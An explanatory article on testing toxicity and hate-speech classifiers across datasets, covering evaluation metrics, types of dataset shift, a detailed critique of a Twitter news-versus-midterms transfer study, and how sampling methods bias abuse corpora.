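# Testing whether a toxicity model trained on one dataset works on another

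## What an out-of-domain test measures

A toxicity model estimates how likely a piece of text is to be toxic. In much of the research, toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion. Websites and social media platforms use these models to hide comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first. Developers build a model by having annotators label thousands of comments as toxic or nontoxic, then training it to predict those labels.

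Suppose a moderation team trained its model on comments about the news and now wants to use it on comments about an election. The team probably already has a score for the model, which is the share it got right of a random tenth or fifth of the labelled comments, set aside before training. But those comments came from the same outlets and months as the training comments, often from the same users, and the same annotators labelled them under the same instructions. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review of the field, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out that this procedure assumes the training data, the test data and all future cases come from one distribution. An election breaks that assumption by bringing new names, new insults and new commenters, and perhaps in less obvious ways too. In the studies they reviewed, every model did significantly worse on a second dataset, and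 they concluded that researchers had severely overestimated how well their models generalise.

To find out about the election, then, the team needs labelled comments from somewhere else. A corpus is a labelled collection of texts or conversations that somebody gathered by one procedure. The corpus a model learns from is the source, and the different corpus it faces afterwards is the target. An in-domain test uses held-out data from the source; an out-of-domain test uses the target. The drop is the first score minus the second, which is also how Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, define it:

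drop = S(source test set) − S(target test set)

where S is any score for which higher is better. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, had almost exactly the moderation team's pair of corpora: conversations around news outlets, and conversations around candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections.

"Domain" is the least precise of these terms. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, acknowledges that the term has no precise definition and uses it broadly for collections of texts that differ in topic or style. For toxicity, a broader definition is more useful, because differences in platform, topic, period, community and labelling procedure can all change a model's score. A difference in period can do this largely on its own. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did sharply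 worse on data from long before or after their training period.

The test has several names. Yin and Zubiaga list cross-dataset testing, cross-application, and cross-domain classification, which some researchers use when the datasets cover different kinds of offensive language. *xList-Hate* (2026) pairs "in-domain" with "cross-dataset", and its procedure allows no adaptation to the new dataset before the test. If the team first adjusts the model on a few hundred election comments, it is instead measuring how easily the model adapts, which may also be worth knowing.

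Much of the evidence concerns hate speech, which is a narrower category than toxicity and covers attacks on people for an aspect of their identity, such as ethnicity or religion. The method of testing is the same for both.

### Detection and forecasting

The team's model does detection, which means labeling a comment that already exists. Forecasting means predicting from the conversation so far whether a later reply, or the rest of the conversation, will be toxic. Saveski and colleagues turned to forecasting because detection works after the fact, which limits its use in preventing toxic replies.

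*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the task in which the model predicts whether a conversation will lead to a personal attack. The model updates its estimate of that probability after each new comment and raises an alert the first time the estimate passes a fixed threshold. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) scores the result by how the conversation ends. If it ends in an attack, an earlier alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If it stays civil, an alert at any point is a false alarm. A long civil conversation therefore gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one, so a target corpus with longer threads could produce a worse score even if people in it wrote in much the same way as those in the training data.

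### From predictions to scores

Detection models, too, mostly output a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Once they have, every test item falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 1,000 news comments, of which 200 are toxic:

| | Toxic | Nontoxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
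| Flagged by the model | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of items with a toxic label, is 20% here. Now imagine that in the election comments only 50 in 1,000 are toxic, and that the model treats each kind of comment just as it did before: it catches 70% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The four cells become 35 and 95 in the top row, 15 and 855 in the second. The usual metrics come out like this:

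| Metric | Calculation at 20% prevalence | 20% toxic | 5% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all labels that are right | (140 + 720) / 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Precision: share of flagged comments that are toxic | 140 / 220 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Recall: share of toxic comments that the model flags | 140 / 200 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate: share of nontoxic comments that the model flags | 80 / 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
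| F1, toxic class | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| F1, nontoxic class | the same, with "nontoxic" as the class to find | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | plain mean of the two F1 scores | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Recall and the false-positive rate do not change, because each is calculated from only one true class. Every other metric in the table does. Accuracy rises and Macro-F1 falls even though the model's behaviour is the same, so a difference in prevalence can create a drop or hide one. Accuracy can also be high for a model that never flags anything, which scores 0.95 on the election comments.

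Researchers often pick Macro-F1 because toxic comments are rare and they want the rare class to count as much as the common one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that it only partly does what they want, since the F1 of each class still depends on how common the other class is. He also found two different formulas in use under the one name. The second takes the average precision of the classes and the average recall of the classes, and then combines those two with the F1 formula. On the news comments the two versions agree to within a thousandth. On the election comments the second gives 0.70 where the first gives 0.66, and Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5. Anyone comparing a drop across two papers should check which one each paper used. (Averaging the recall of the two classes gives 0.80 in both columns, and Opitz finds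 that this metric does ignore prevalence.)

The choice of metric can also change which model looks best. In the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, an older recurrent network called CRAFT had a higher F1 than BERT-base, a small transformer model (68.5% against 66.9%), but BERT-base had higher accuracy (65.3% against 62.8%). CRAFT caught more of the conversations that went bad, but it also raised an alert in 55.5% of the civil ones, against 39.5% for BERT-base. Both false-alarm rates are high, and Kim and colleagues cite a user study in which 62% of users reported false alarms as a common problem.

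All the metrics so far need a threshold. If the team raises it, the model flags fewer comments, recall falls or stays level, and precision usually improves. A threshold that worked well on the news comments may work poorly on the election comments, even if the model still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Two other metrics measure only the ranking, so they need no threshold.

The first is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nontoxic one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second is average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is the mean of the precision values at each toxic item, going down the ranking from the top.

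Changing the prevalence of toxic comments can change average precision without changing AUC. Suppose five comments, ordered from highest score to lowest, are nontoxic, toxic, toxic, nontoxic and nontoxic. The toxic comment ranks higher in four of the six possible toxic-nontoxic pairs, so AUC is 0.67. Precision is 1/2 at the first toxic comment and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.58. Duplicating every nontoxic comment cuts prevalence from 40% to 25%, which leaves AUC at 0.67 but lowers average precision to 0.42.

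McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that make the reason visible. Write t for the score of a randomly drawn toxic item, FPR(t) for the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and E for the average over such draws:

AUC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

average precision = 1 − (share of nontoxic items) × E[ FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t ]

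Prevalence and division by the share of items above t appear only in the second. The division gives a false positive near the top of the ranking more weight than one lower down.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer AUC or average precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, includes a simulation with a rare positive class in which AUC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32, and warns that AUC alone can mislead in such cases. McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that average precision is the better metric whenever one class is rare, and argue that the choice should depend on how the model will be used. Moderators who only have time to review the highest-scoring comments care most about mistakes among those comments, which favours average precision. However, average precision is awkward for comparing one model on two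 corpora, because a model that scores at random gets an average precision equal to the prevalence of toxic comments, so the baseline differs between corpora.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public hate speech models on 240,000 annotated tweets, drawn at random from a single day and covering eight languages and four countries. Average precision was 9.4%, against 40% on existing academic datasets. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, so 9.4% is still far above guessing, and the low prevalence explains some of the gap. The models also gave high scores to tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. These made up about a third, on average, of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each language or country.

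### Three ways a target can differ from its source

Statisticians classify differences between training and test data by which probabilities change. Let x be a text and y its label. The definitions here follow *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023).

Under covariate shift, the two corpora contain different texts, so P(x) differs, but any given text would get the same label in both, so P(y|x) does not. Election comments mention ballots, rallies and candidates' nicknames that rarely came up under news stories. An insult built on a new nickname is as toxic as an old insult, but it was not in the training data. A model can miss almost all toxic texts as a result. In *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a Portuguese model trained on general social media posts was tested on synthetic texts attacking minorities and found 10 of the 2,472 toxic ones, a recall of 0.4%. The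 paper's explanation is that toxicity on social media tends to be explicit and impulsive, while hatred of minorities is often implicit. The labelling rules may also have differed, so this is probably not purely covariate shift.

Prevalence shift is a change in the share of toxic items, P(y), while the distribution of content within the toxic and nontoxic classes, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, the usual insults might arrive in greater numbers on the night of a televised debate. The share of toxic items varies greatly between published corpora. The class counts in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) imply that 26%, 32% and 83% of tweets are abusive in three well-known Twitter corpora. The automatic pipeline in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) flagged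 15.2% of a collection of election posts. These figures rest on different definitions, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range, and the way the collectors searched for tweets must have a good deal to do with it.

Prevalence shift alone can also make a model's probabilities too high on the target, even if they are accurate on the source. In the invented example, a flagged comment had a 64% chance of being toxic when prevalence was 20%, and a 27% chance when it was 5%.

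Concept shift occurs when the same text gets a different label because the meaning of the class has changed, so P(y|x) differs. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators counted political groups among the possible targets of hate and labelled a German tweet calling the Greens vermin as hateful. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviews 140 publications and finds no common definition of toxic content. It quotes a definition of hate speech that lists race, religion, gender, disability and several other characteristics, but not political allegiance. Under that definition, the tweet is not hate speech. This disagreement is especially problematic for a model that will be used during an election. Meanings also change without anyone rewriting the guidelines, as when a group reclaims a slur, an example from *Hatevolution* (2025).

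The terminology is inconsistent, and "label shift" is the worst case. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses it to mean prevalence shift, while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it to mean concept shift. González and colleagues call prevalence shift "prior probability shift" and list half a dozen other names for it. The safest way to tell which shift a paper means is to look for the formula.

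Moving from news to an election usually brings all three shifts together, and concept shift is the one that more source data cannot fix. González and colleagues note that a model can only learn about it from new information, such as labels from the target. Concept shift also makes the score harder to interpret. If the news annotators would have called a comment toxic but the election annotators did not, a model that flags it is marked wrong even though it correctly applied the standard it learned from the news data.

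## A worked case: Twitter conversations about news outlets and midterm candidates

Saveski and colleagues mainly studied how the toxicity of a Twitter conversation relates to its structure, meaning who replies to whom, who follows whom and how far the replies branch. They describe their out-of-domain test in four sentences near the end of the paper. They report small drops in performance, but these are hard to judge without knowing how they collected and labelled the conversations and set up two forecasting tasks.

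### The conversations

The researchers picked five news outlets with large followings: the New York Times and CNN on the left, the Wall Street Journal in the middle, and Fox News and Breitbart on the right. They collected conversations that began with a tweet from one of these accounts or a tweet from anyone that mentioned one. They did the same for candidates in the 2018 midterms, of whom 1,430 out of 3,339 had a Twitter account.

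| | News | Midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 outlets | 1,430 candidates |
| Period | May 2018 to May 2019 | One month before the election to four months after |
| Conversations | 510,000 | 676,800 |
| Tweets | 32.6 million | 25.8 million |
| Users | 2.4 million | 2 million |
| Tweets per conversation (mean) | 64 | 38 |

The midterms period adds up to five months, which matches Saveski and colleagues' conference poster, so the "four months" in the paper's abstract is probably a mistake.

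At the time, Twitter's data service linked each reply to the tweet it answered but had no way to retrieve all the replies to a tweet. Because a reply automatically mentions everyone earlier in its chain, the researchers collected every mention of an outlet or candidate, which included replies far down the thread. They then used the links between tweets to rebuild each conversation. They left out tweets that nobody answered and strings of replies by a single user. Every day they also downloaded the follower lists of everyone who had tweeted in the previous 24 hours, so they knew who followed whom at about the time of each tweet.

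They used these data to build a tree and two graphs for each conversation. The reply tree connects each tweet to the tweet it replies to. The reply graph connects users who have replied to each other, and the follow graph connects users who follow each other.

### The labels

There were too many tweets (58.5 million) to label by hand, so the researchers used Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. Its developers trained the first version on 100,000 Wikipedia comments and have since retrained it on more data.

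The researchers needed a threshold to turn these probabilities into labels. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 3,000 randomly chosen tweets as toxic or nontoxic. Three workers judged each tweet, and the researchers took the majority label. Agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The researchers then used 600 of the tweets to choose a threshold that balanced precision and recall, which was 0.531, and checked it on the other 2,400.

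| | All 2,400 test tweets | Test tweets on which the workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

If precision and recall were about equal on the test tweets, an F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.82 imply that roughly 24% of the tweets were toxic. Labeling every tweet nontoxic would then have had an accuracy of about 0.76, only 0.06 below the model's.

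All 3,000 tweets came from the first five months of the news corpus, so the researchers had no direct evidence of how well Perspective, or their threshold, worked on tweets about candidates. They did find the same patterns in their later analyses with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. Using one automatic labeller for both corpora also removes a difference found in most cross-corpus tests, where a second team of annotators follows its own guidelines.

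### Forecasting how a conversation will turn out

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task of predicting from the start of a conversation whether it would get out of hand. Saveski and colleagues instead predict whether the rest of a conversation will be more toxic than expected from its opening.

The qualification about the opening matters because toxicity tends to continue. When participants replied to one another in the news corpus, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, against 18% of replies to nontoxic ones. The midterms figures were 27% and 16%. A model could therefore look good just by counting the toxic tweets so far. To prevent this, Saveski and colleagues built the labels as follows:

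1. Fix the length of the opening, which they call the prefix, at somewhere between 10 and 100 replies. Keep only conversations at least twice that long.
2. Group together conversations with the same number of toxic tweets in the prefix, and discard any group with fewer than 200 conversations.
3. For each conversation, calculate the share of toxic tweets in everything after the prefix.
4. Label the conversation positive if that share is above the median for its group, and negative if it is below.

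About half of each group is positive, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and knowing the number of toxic tweets in the prefix doesn't help. "Positive" is also relative to the group. Suppose the median is 10% for conversations with no toxic tweets in the first ten replies, and 30% for conversations with four. A conversation that starts with no toxic tweets and then turns 15% toxic is positive, while one that starts with four and continues at 25% is negative, even though it is more toxic.

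The model receives nine groups of features, all calculated from the prefix:

| Feature group | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Content toxicity | Mean, spread and range of the tweets' Perspective scores |
| Reply tree | Depth, width and branching of the replies |
| Reply graph | Size, density and clustering of the network of who replied to whom |
| Follow graph | The same for who follows whom |
| Subgraphs | Counts of each pattern of links among pairs and trios of users |
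| Embeddedness | How many accounts two participants both follow |
| Political alignment | Participants' leanings, estimated from the websites they link to |
| Arrival sequence | The order in which new users join |
| Rate | Time between replies |

None of these features includes the text of the tweets, so a candidate's nickname or a new insult can affect the forecast only by changing a Perspective score. Much of the change in vocabulary between news and election conversations therefore never reaches the model, which makes this a rather different test from moving an ordinary text classifier from one to the other.

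The researchers tried several learning methods and got the best results with gradient-boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. They tuned only the number of trees, from 10 to 10,000. They computed the in-domain scores with nested cross-validation, dividing the corpus into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had been the test set. They chose the number of trees using a further five-way split of the training parts, so the test part played no role in the choice.

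With all the features, accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.64 in the news corpus and between 0.61 and 0.63 in the midterms corpus, depending on how many of the first replies the model was given. This is clearly better than guessing, but the model was still wrong more than a third of the time. Without the content toxicity features, and with only the first ten replies, the model scored 0.616 on news and 0.599 on midterms. This structural model beat one that used only the content toxicity features, and a model that combined both kinds of feature beat either one.

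Giving the model more of a conversation did not improve its predictions, and in the news corpus accuracy fell as the prefix grew. Saveski and colleagues suggest two reasons. Long conversations are scarcer, so the news corpus shrinks from 149,000 usable conversations with a prefix of 10 to 36,000 with a prefix of 100. Longer prefixes also allow more distinct counts of toxic tweets, which creates more groups, each with its own median, and makes the task harder. Because the task changes with prefix length, scores at 10 and 100 replies are not directly comparable.

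### Forecasting which reply is toxic

The other task is to predict whether a particular user's next reply will be toxic. The model is given the user and the tweet they are about to reply to, but not the text of the reply. When someone opens a conversation, Twitter has to choose which branch of replies to show first. If it could estimate where that person was most likely to post something toxic, it could put those branches lower down.

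Some topics attract more toxicity than others, and a model might learn to recognise the topic or the outlet's audience instead of anything about the user. Saveski and colleagues dealt with this by comparing replies within a single conversation:

1. Draw one toxic and one nontoxic reply from the same conversation, leaving out replies to oneself and direct replies to the opening tweet.
2. Reconstruct the conversation as it stood just before each of them, and calculate the features at that moment.
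3. Subtract one set of features from the other.
4. Have the model predict from the differences which of the two replies is toxic. In exactly half of the pairs the toxic reply comes first, so guessing again scores 0.5.

The researchers took at most one pair from each conversation, which gave them 96,520 pairs from the news conversations and 50,143 from the midterm conversations. They used only replies with a Perspective score below 0.25 or above 0.75, which excluded borderline replies.

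This case uses ten groups of features. The most informative describes the state of the conversation, including how many replies have been toxic so far and how many of those the user wrote or received. Others describe the user's relationship with the author of the tweet they are answering, their relationship with whoever started the conversation, their place in the reply and follow graphs, and the accounts that both they and toxic participants follow.

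| Features | News accuracy | Midterms accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.712 | 0.737 |
| All except conversation state | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Conversation state only | 0.676 | 0.705 |
| User and author of the tweet they answer | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| Common follows with toxic and nontoxic participants | 0.595 | 0.615 |
| Political alignment | 0.510 | 0.512 |

The researchers describe the model without conversation state as structural, but that isn't entirely accurate. Its features include whether the tweet the user is answering is toxic, and that information comes from the text. Political alignment was almost useless by itself, which may surprise people who assume that toxicity in political threads is mostly between left and right.

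These accuracies would not carry over to a moderation queue. On a real platform nobody knows in advance that exactly one of two replies is toxic, and many replies are borderline. As a way of comparing corpora, though, the design has a real advantage: both tasks have balanced labels, so the difference in prevalence between news and midterms should not distort the accuracy in the way it did in the invented example of the moderation team. (The forecast for whole conversations may be an exception, for a reason that comes up below.)

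### The transfer test

For the test across domains, the researchers divided each corpus into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained a model on one corpus, choosing the number of trees by cross-validation within its training set, and then tested it on the held-out fifth of each corpus. They repeated this with the roles reversed. They report the following falls in accuracy:

| Task | "In the news" | "In the midterms" |
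|---|---|---|
| How the conversation turns out | 1.7% to 6.2% | 1.7% to 4.7% |
| Which reply is toxic | Under 1% | Under 1% |

They add that the models for whole conversations still did much better than random, and conclude that in both tasks the models "make sensible out-of-domain predictions". The ranges presumably cover the different prefix lengths, but the paper has no table of the individual scores.

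The forecast for single replies may hold up so much better because of how the tasks are designed, though Saveski and colleagues do not discuss this. Half of the news conversations reached 10 replies within five minutes, while half of the midterms conversations did so within an hour. A tree that learned from news to treat a ten-minute wait as slow would therefore classify many midterms conversations as slow. The reply task has no features for the speed of replies, and because it uses differences between two moments in the same conversation, anything constant throughout that conversation cancels out.

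Some relationships between structure and toxicity also differ between the corpora. One feature, the Wiener index, is the average distance between tweets in the reply tree, and is high when people argue back and forth at length. Conversations with a higher index tended to be more toxic in the news corpus, but there was hardly any such trend in the midterms corpus. Among conversations of similar size, the two corpora were more alike, and a higher index went with less toxicity in all but the smaller news conversations. A model trained on one corpus could easily have learned a rule that did not fit the other. Neither explanation has direct support, because the researchers did not report the transfer scores for each group of features.

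### What the transfer results leave open

Four details are missing, and some of them change what the numbers mean.

The 6.2% fall that Saveski and colleagues report could be in percentage points or relative to the original score. If a model scores 0.61 on its own corpus, a fall of 6.2 percentage points takes it to 0.548, which leaves less than half of its original margin over guessing. A relative fall of 6.2% takes it only to 0.572. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the percent sign both ways. They describe a fall in probability from 0.315 to 0.206 as 11%, which is in percentage points, but they call toxic replies 65% more likely after a toxic tweet, which is relative. Percentage points seem more likely here, if only because the 11% also describes a fall.

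**Which corpus each range refers to.** A drop "in the news" could mean a drop for models trained on news or for models tested on news. The description of the procedure suggests the training corpus, since a model is tested on its own test set and then on the other. The results for single replies suggest the test corpus instead. In cross-validation, the midterms model scored 0.737 on its own corpus. If the ranges referred to the training corpus, this model would lose less than a point on news and score above 0.727 there. It is hard to believe that it would beat a model trained on news with nearly twice as many pairs, which scored 0.712.

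The numbers make more sense if the researchers compared two models on the same test set, with the midterms model scoring slightly below 0.712 on news. In that case they were reporting the gap to the target-trained model, which is that model's score minus the source-trained model's score, both on the target's test data. The 1.7% to 6.2% would then belong to models trained on midterms and tested on news. For whole conversations, the two corpora have such similar in-domain scores that the choice of comparison makes little difference to the size of the effect, but it reverses the direction.

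The in-domain results for whole conversations have confidence intervals, but the transfer results do not. For the reply task, a test set containing a fifth of the pairs would have about 19,300 pairs for news and 10,000 for midterms. At those sizes, sampling error alone gives the difference between one model's two scores a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way, so a drop of under 1% could be no drop at all. For whole conversations with a prefix of 100, the news test set would have about 7,200 conversations, and the accuracy on that set alone would have a margin of 1.1 points. A drop of 1.7 points might therefore be mostly noise, but a drop of 6.2 points almost certainly is not.

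Saveski and colleagues don't say which corpus's medians set the labels in the transfer test. This is probably the most serious omission, though it affects only the forecast for whole conversations. They define the label in one place by the median of all conversations in the group, and in another by the median of those in the training set, but a transfer test has two training sets. Suppose that, for a given number of toxic tweets in the prefix, the median is 24% in the news corpus and 20% in the midterms corpus. A midterms conversation that continues at 22% would be labeled positive if the midterms median were used, but negative if the news median were used.

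Both choices have drawbacks. With the news medians, the labels mean the same thing in both corpora, but if the midterms conversations are generally less toxic, fewer than half of them would be positive. A model that always predicted "negative" would then score above 0.5, so comparing the result with random guessing at 0.5 would make the model look better than it is. With the midterms medians, the test set stays balanced, but the same conversation can get different labels in the two corpora. The researchers would have introduced this concept shift themselves. It could cause part of the reported drop, and better features would not remove that part.

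Saveski's doctoral thesis, *Polarization and toxicity in political discourse online* (2020), is older and longer than the paper and covers the same conversations and both forecasting tasks. Its abstract does not mention a transfer test. The replication code, which the GitHub account msaveski lists among its public projects, is a more likely place to find an answer. Saveski and colleagues also released the anonymised data, so another team could rerun the transfer test under each set of medians and report the scores.

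## Choosing the corpora and listing how they differ

Even a complete set of transfer scores from Saveski and colleagues would apply only to differences like those between news and midterms conversations. A drop in score from one corpus to another reflects every difference between them at once, so anyone choosing a pair, or judging someone else's choice, should first list how the two corpora differ.

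| What can differ | What to find out | News and midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Length limits, threading, moderation rules | Twitter for both |
| Language | Languages, dialects, any language filter | Presumably almost all English |
| Country | Where the events and the users are | US accounts in both |
| Period | First and last dates, and their overlap | The midterms' five months fall inside the news year |
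| Topic | What people are discussing | General news against campaigns and Congress, with a lot of politics in both |
| Community | Who is talking, and what they tolerate | Audiences of 5 large outlets against people talking to or about 1,430 candidates |
| Sampling method | Random draw, keywords, accounts or user reports | By account, through the same pipeline |
| Labellers | Who or what chose the labels, under which instructions | Perspective, with one threshold |
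| Unit of analysis | Comment, pair of replies or conversation, and how much context | The same two units in both |

The two datasets are built around different accounts, so their audiences and part of their topic also differ, but nearly everything else is the same. This pair can therefore test whether a model trained on conversations around one set of American political accounts works around another set, on the same platform at about the same time. It can't show how the model would do on Reddit, in another country or with a moderation team's own labels. Saveski and colleagues suspect that many of their findings would hold on other platforms, but acknowledge that they studied mostly political conversations.

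The difference in accounts between the corpora still matters. About 45% of users in the news corpus posted only one tweet, compared with 39% in the midterms corpus. A toxic tweet in the midterms corpus was more likely to get a toxic reply if its author had more followers than the person replying, but this difference in followers hardly mattered in the news corpus.

The overlap in dates makes the test easier than the moderation team's real task, which is to train a model on past conversations and use it on future ones. Saveski and colleagues don't describe splitting their data by date, so a model could have been trained on news conversations from spring 2019 and then tested on conversations from October 2018. This is probably less of a problem for their models than for one that reads the text. A team that wants to know how well its model will work during the next election should still pick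 a target corpus that begins after its training data ends.

### How the sampling method shapes a corpus

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains little of it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers who want more examples therefore look where they expect abuse. Some begin with a random sample and add posts likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom moderators have blocked. Others search for particular words or topics. Wiegand and colleagues call the first method boosted random sampling and the second biased sampling.

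Wiegand and colleagues' main example of biased sampling is a popular Twitter corpus that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy searched for words likely to appear alongside abuse, and ended up with many sexist tweets about women commentating on football. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the corpus by how strongly they were associated with the abusive label, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter corpus built by boosted random sampling, the top of the list was mostly swear words and insults.

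They then trained a classifier on the Waseem corpus and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. An in-domain test would not reveal this problem, because "football" also predicts abuse in the held-out tweets. When the researchers removed 25 such topic words from the corpus, Macro-F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%.

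The corpus also has very few abusive authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well by learning how these three people write. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, and adding randomly sampled posts that contain the suspicious words. Listing the words most associated with each label takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any transfer test.

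Sampling can affect how well a model transfers more than platform does. A model trained on Wikipedia comments had a Macro-F1 of 88.2% in-domain and 85.8% on the boosted random Twitter corpus. A model trained on that Twitter corpus scored 87.3% in-domain but 64.8% on the Waseem corpus, even though both corpora consist of tweets. The corpora also use different definitions of abuse, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

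Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, object that Wiegand and colleagues compared sampling methods across corpora from different places. They applied both methods to the same source, drawing sets of 20,000 posts from a collection of Wikipedia comments and then from a collection of comments on news sites. These are in-domain F1 scores for the abusive class:

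| Source | Random sample | Posts on contentious topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6% | 52.0% |
| News site comments | 33.7% | 28.9% |

The topic samples were harder to classify in both cases, but the difference between the two sources was larger, so Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling. This correction is fair but limited. They took their topic samples from other people's collections, so they could not recreate a corpus in which three accounts write most of the abuse. They also trained and tested on samples drawn in the same way, and left mixing them for future work. Their experiment shows which samples are hard to classify but gives little evidence about which models transfer.

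Razo and Kübler also searched the news site comments for a single term, "Trump". Of the comments they found, 13.6% were abusive, compared with 8.1% of a random sample. A team that builds its election corpus by searching for politicians' names can probably expect a similar increase.

Sampling by account, as Saveski and colleagues did, avoids selecting for particular words but has its own biases. Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020) built another corpus from the 2018 midterms for *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*. They followed 786 candidates for the House of Representatives from mid-September until election day, whereas most of Saveski and colleagues' midterms period came after the election. Two corpora of tweets about the same midterms can therefore cover different candidates and different periods.

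Replies were also spread very unevenly across candidates. In Hua and colleagues' data, Nancy Pelosi's tweets received 82,100 replies and another candidate's received five. If the same is true of Saveski and colleagues' corpus, it is far less varied than one would expect from 1,430 candidates, and a few famous politicians may account for much of the result. A tester can check this by counting the conversations per account, and can cap that number if necessary.

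An account-based sample also doesn't show whom a toxic tweet is aimed at. Hua and colleagues checked 100 replies to candidates that Perspective had scored as toxic and found that 75 attacked the candidate, compared with 56 of 100 tweets that only mentioned a candidate. In the extreme case of Omar Navarro, a Republican running against Maxine Waters, 91 of 100 flagged replies were hostile but only 18 were hostile to him, because many people used his threads to attack Waters. "Sent to a candidate" would therefore be a poor label for a model meant to detect abuse of candidates, though this doesn't matter for a model that looks for toxicity in general.

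### Changing one factor at a time

Two existing corpora will differ on most of the checklist. A researcher can instead build corpora that differ in only one respect. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) built corpora that differ only in topic. They used keywords to collect 20,000 English tweets from 2020 and 2021 on each of religion, gender, race, politics and sports, and had the same pool of 20 annotators label them as hateful, offensive or normal. They did the same in Turkish. In English, a model trained on one topic and tested on another reached, on average, 96% of the score of a model trained on the test topic, compared with 92% in Turkish.

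Those percentages are less impressive than they look. The score was a weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, and about 66% of the English tweets were normal. A model that labelled every tweet normal would score about 0.52, nearly two thirds of a typical in-domain score. Even so, the models lost little when only the topic changed.

In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) separately varied the two factors that "DoDo" stands for, domain (football or politics) and demographic (the gender of the person addressed). They collected 28,000 tweets addressed to British members of parliament (MPs) and players in England's top football divisions, with 7,000 each for male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs.

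Each group has 3,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. The researchers drew the validation and test tweets at random to give them a realistic share of abuse. They also drew half of the training tweets at random, but every tweet in the other half contained at least one of 731 profanities and identity terms. This keyword sampling distorts the training data but provides enough abusive examples to train the model, and the random test set avoids the distortion. Annotators labelled every tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive.

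The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on every combination of the four groups. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the Macro-F1 scores. Every model in the comparison below was trained on 6,000 tweets from two groups. The last column is the gap to the target-trained model, calculated from the researchers' scores.

| Trained on | Same kind of target | Other kind of target | Drop | Gap |
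|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.576 (MPs) | 0.078 | 0.106 |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.560 (footballers) | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.724 (women) | −0.006 | −0.002 |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.690 (men) | 0.032 | 0.028 |

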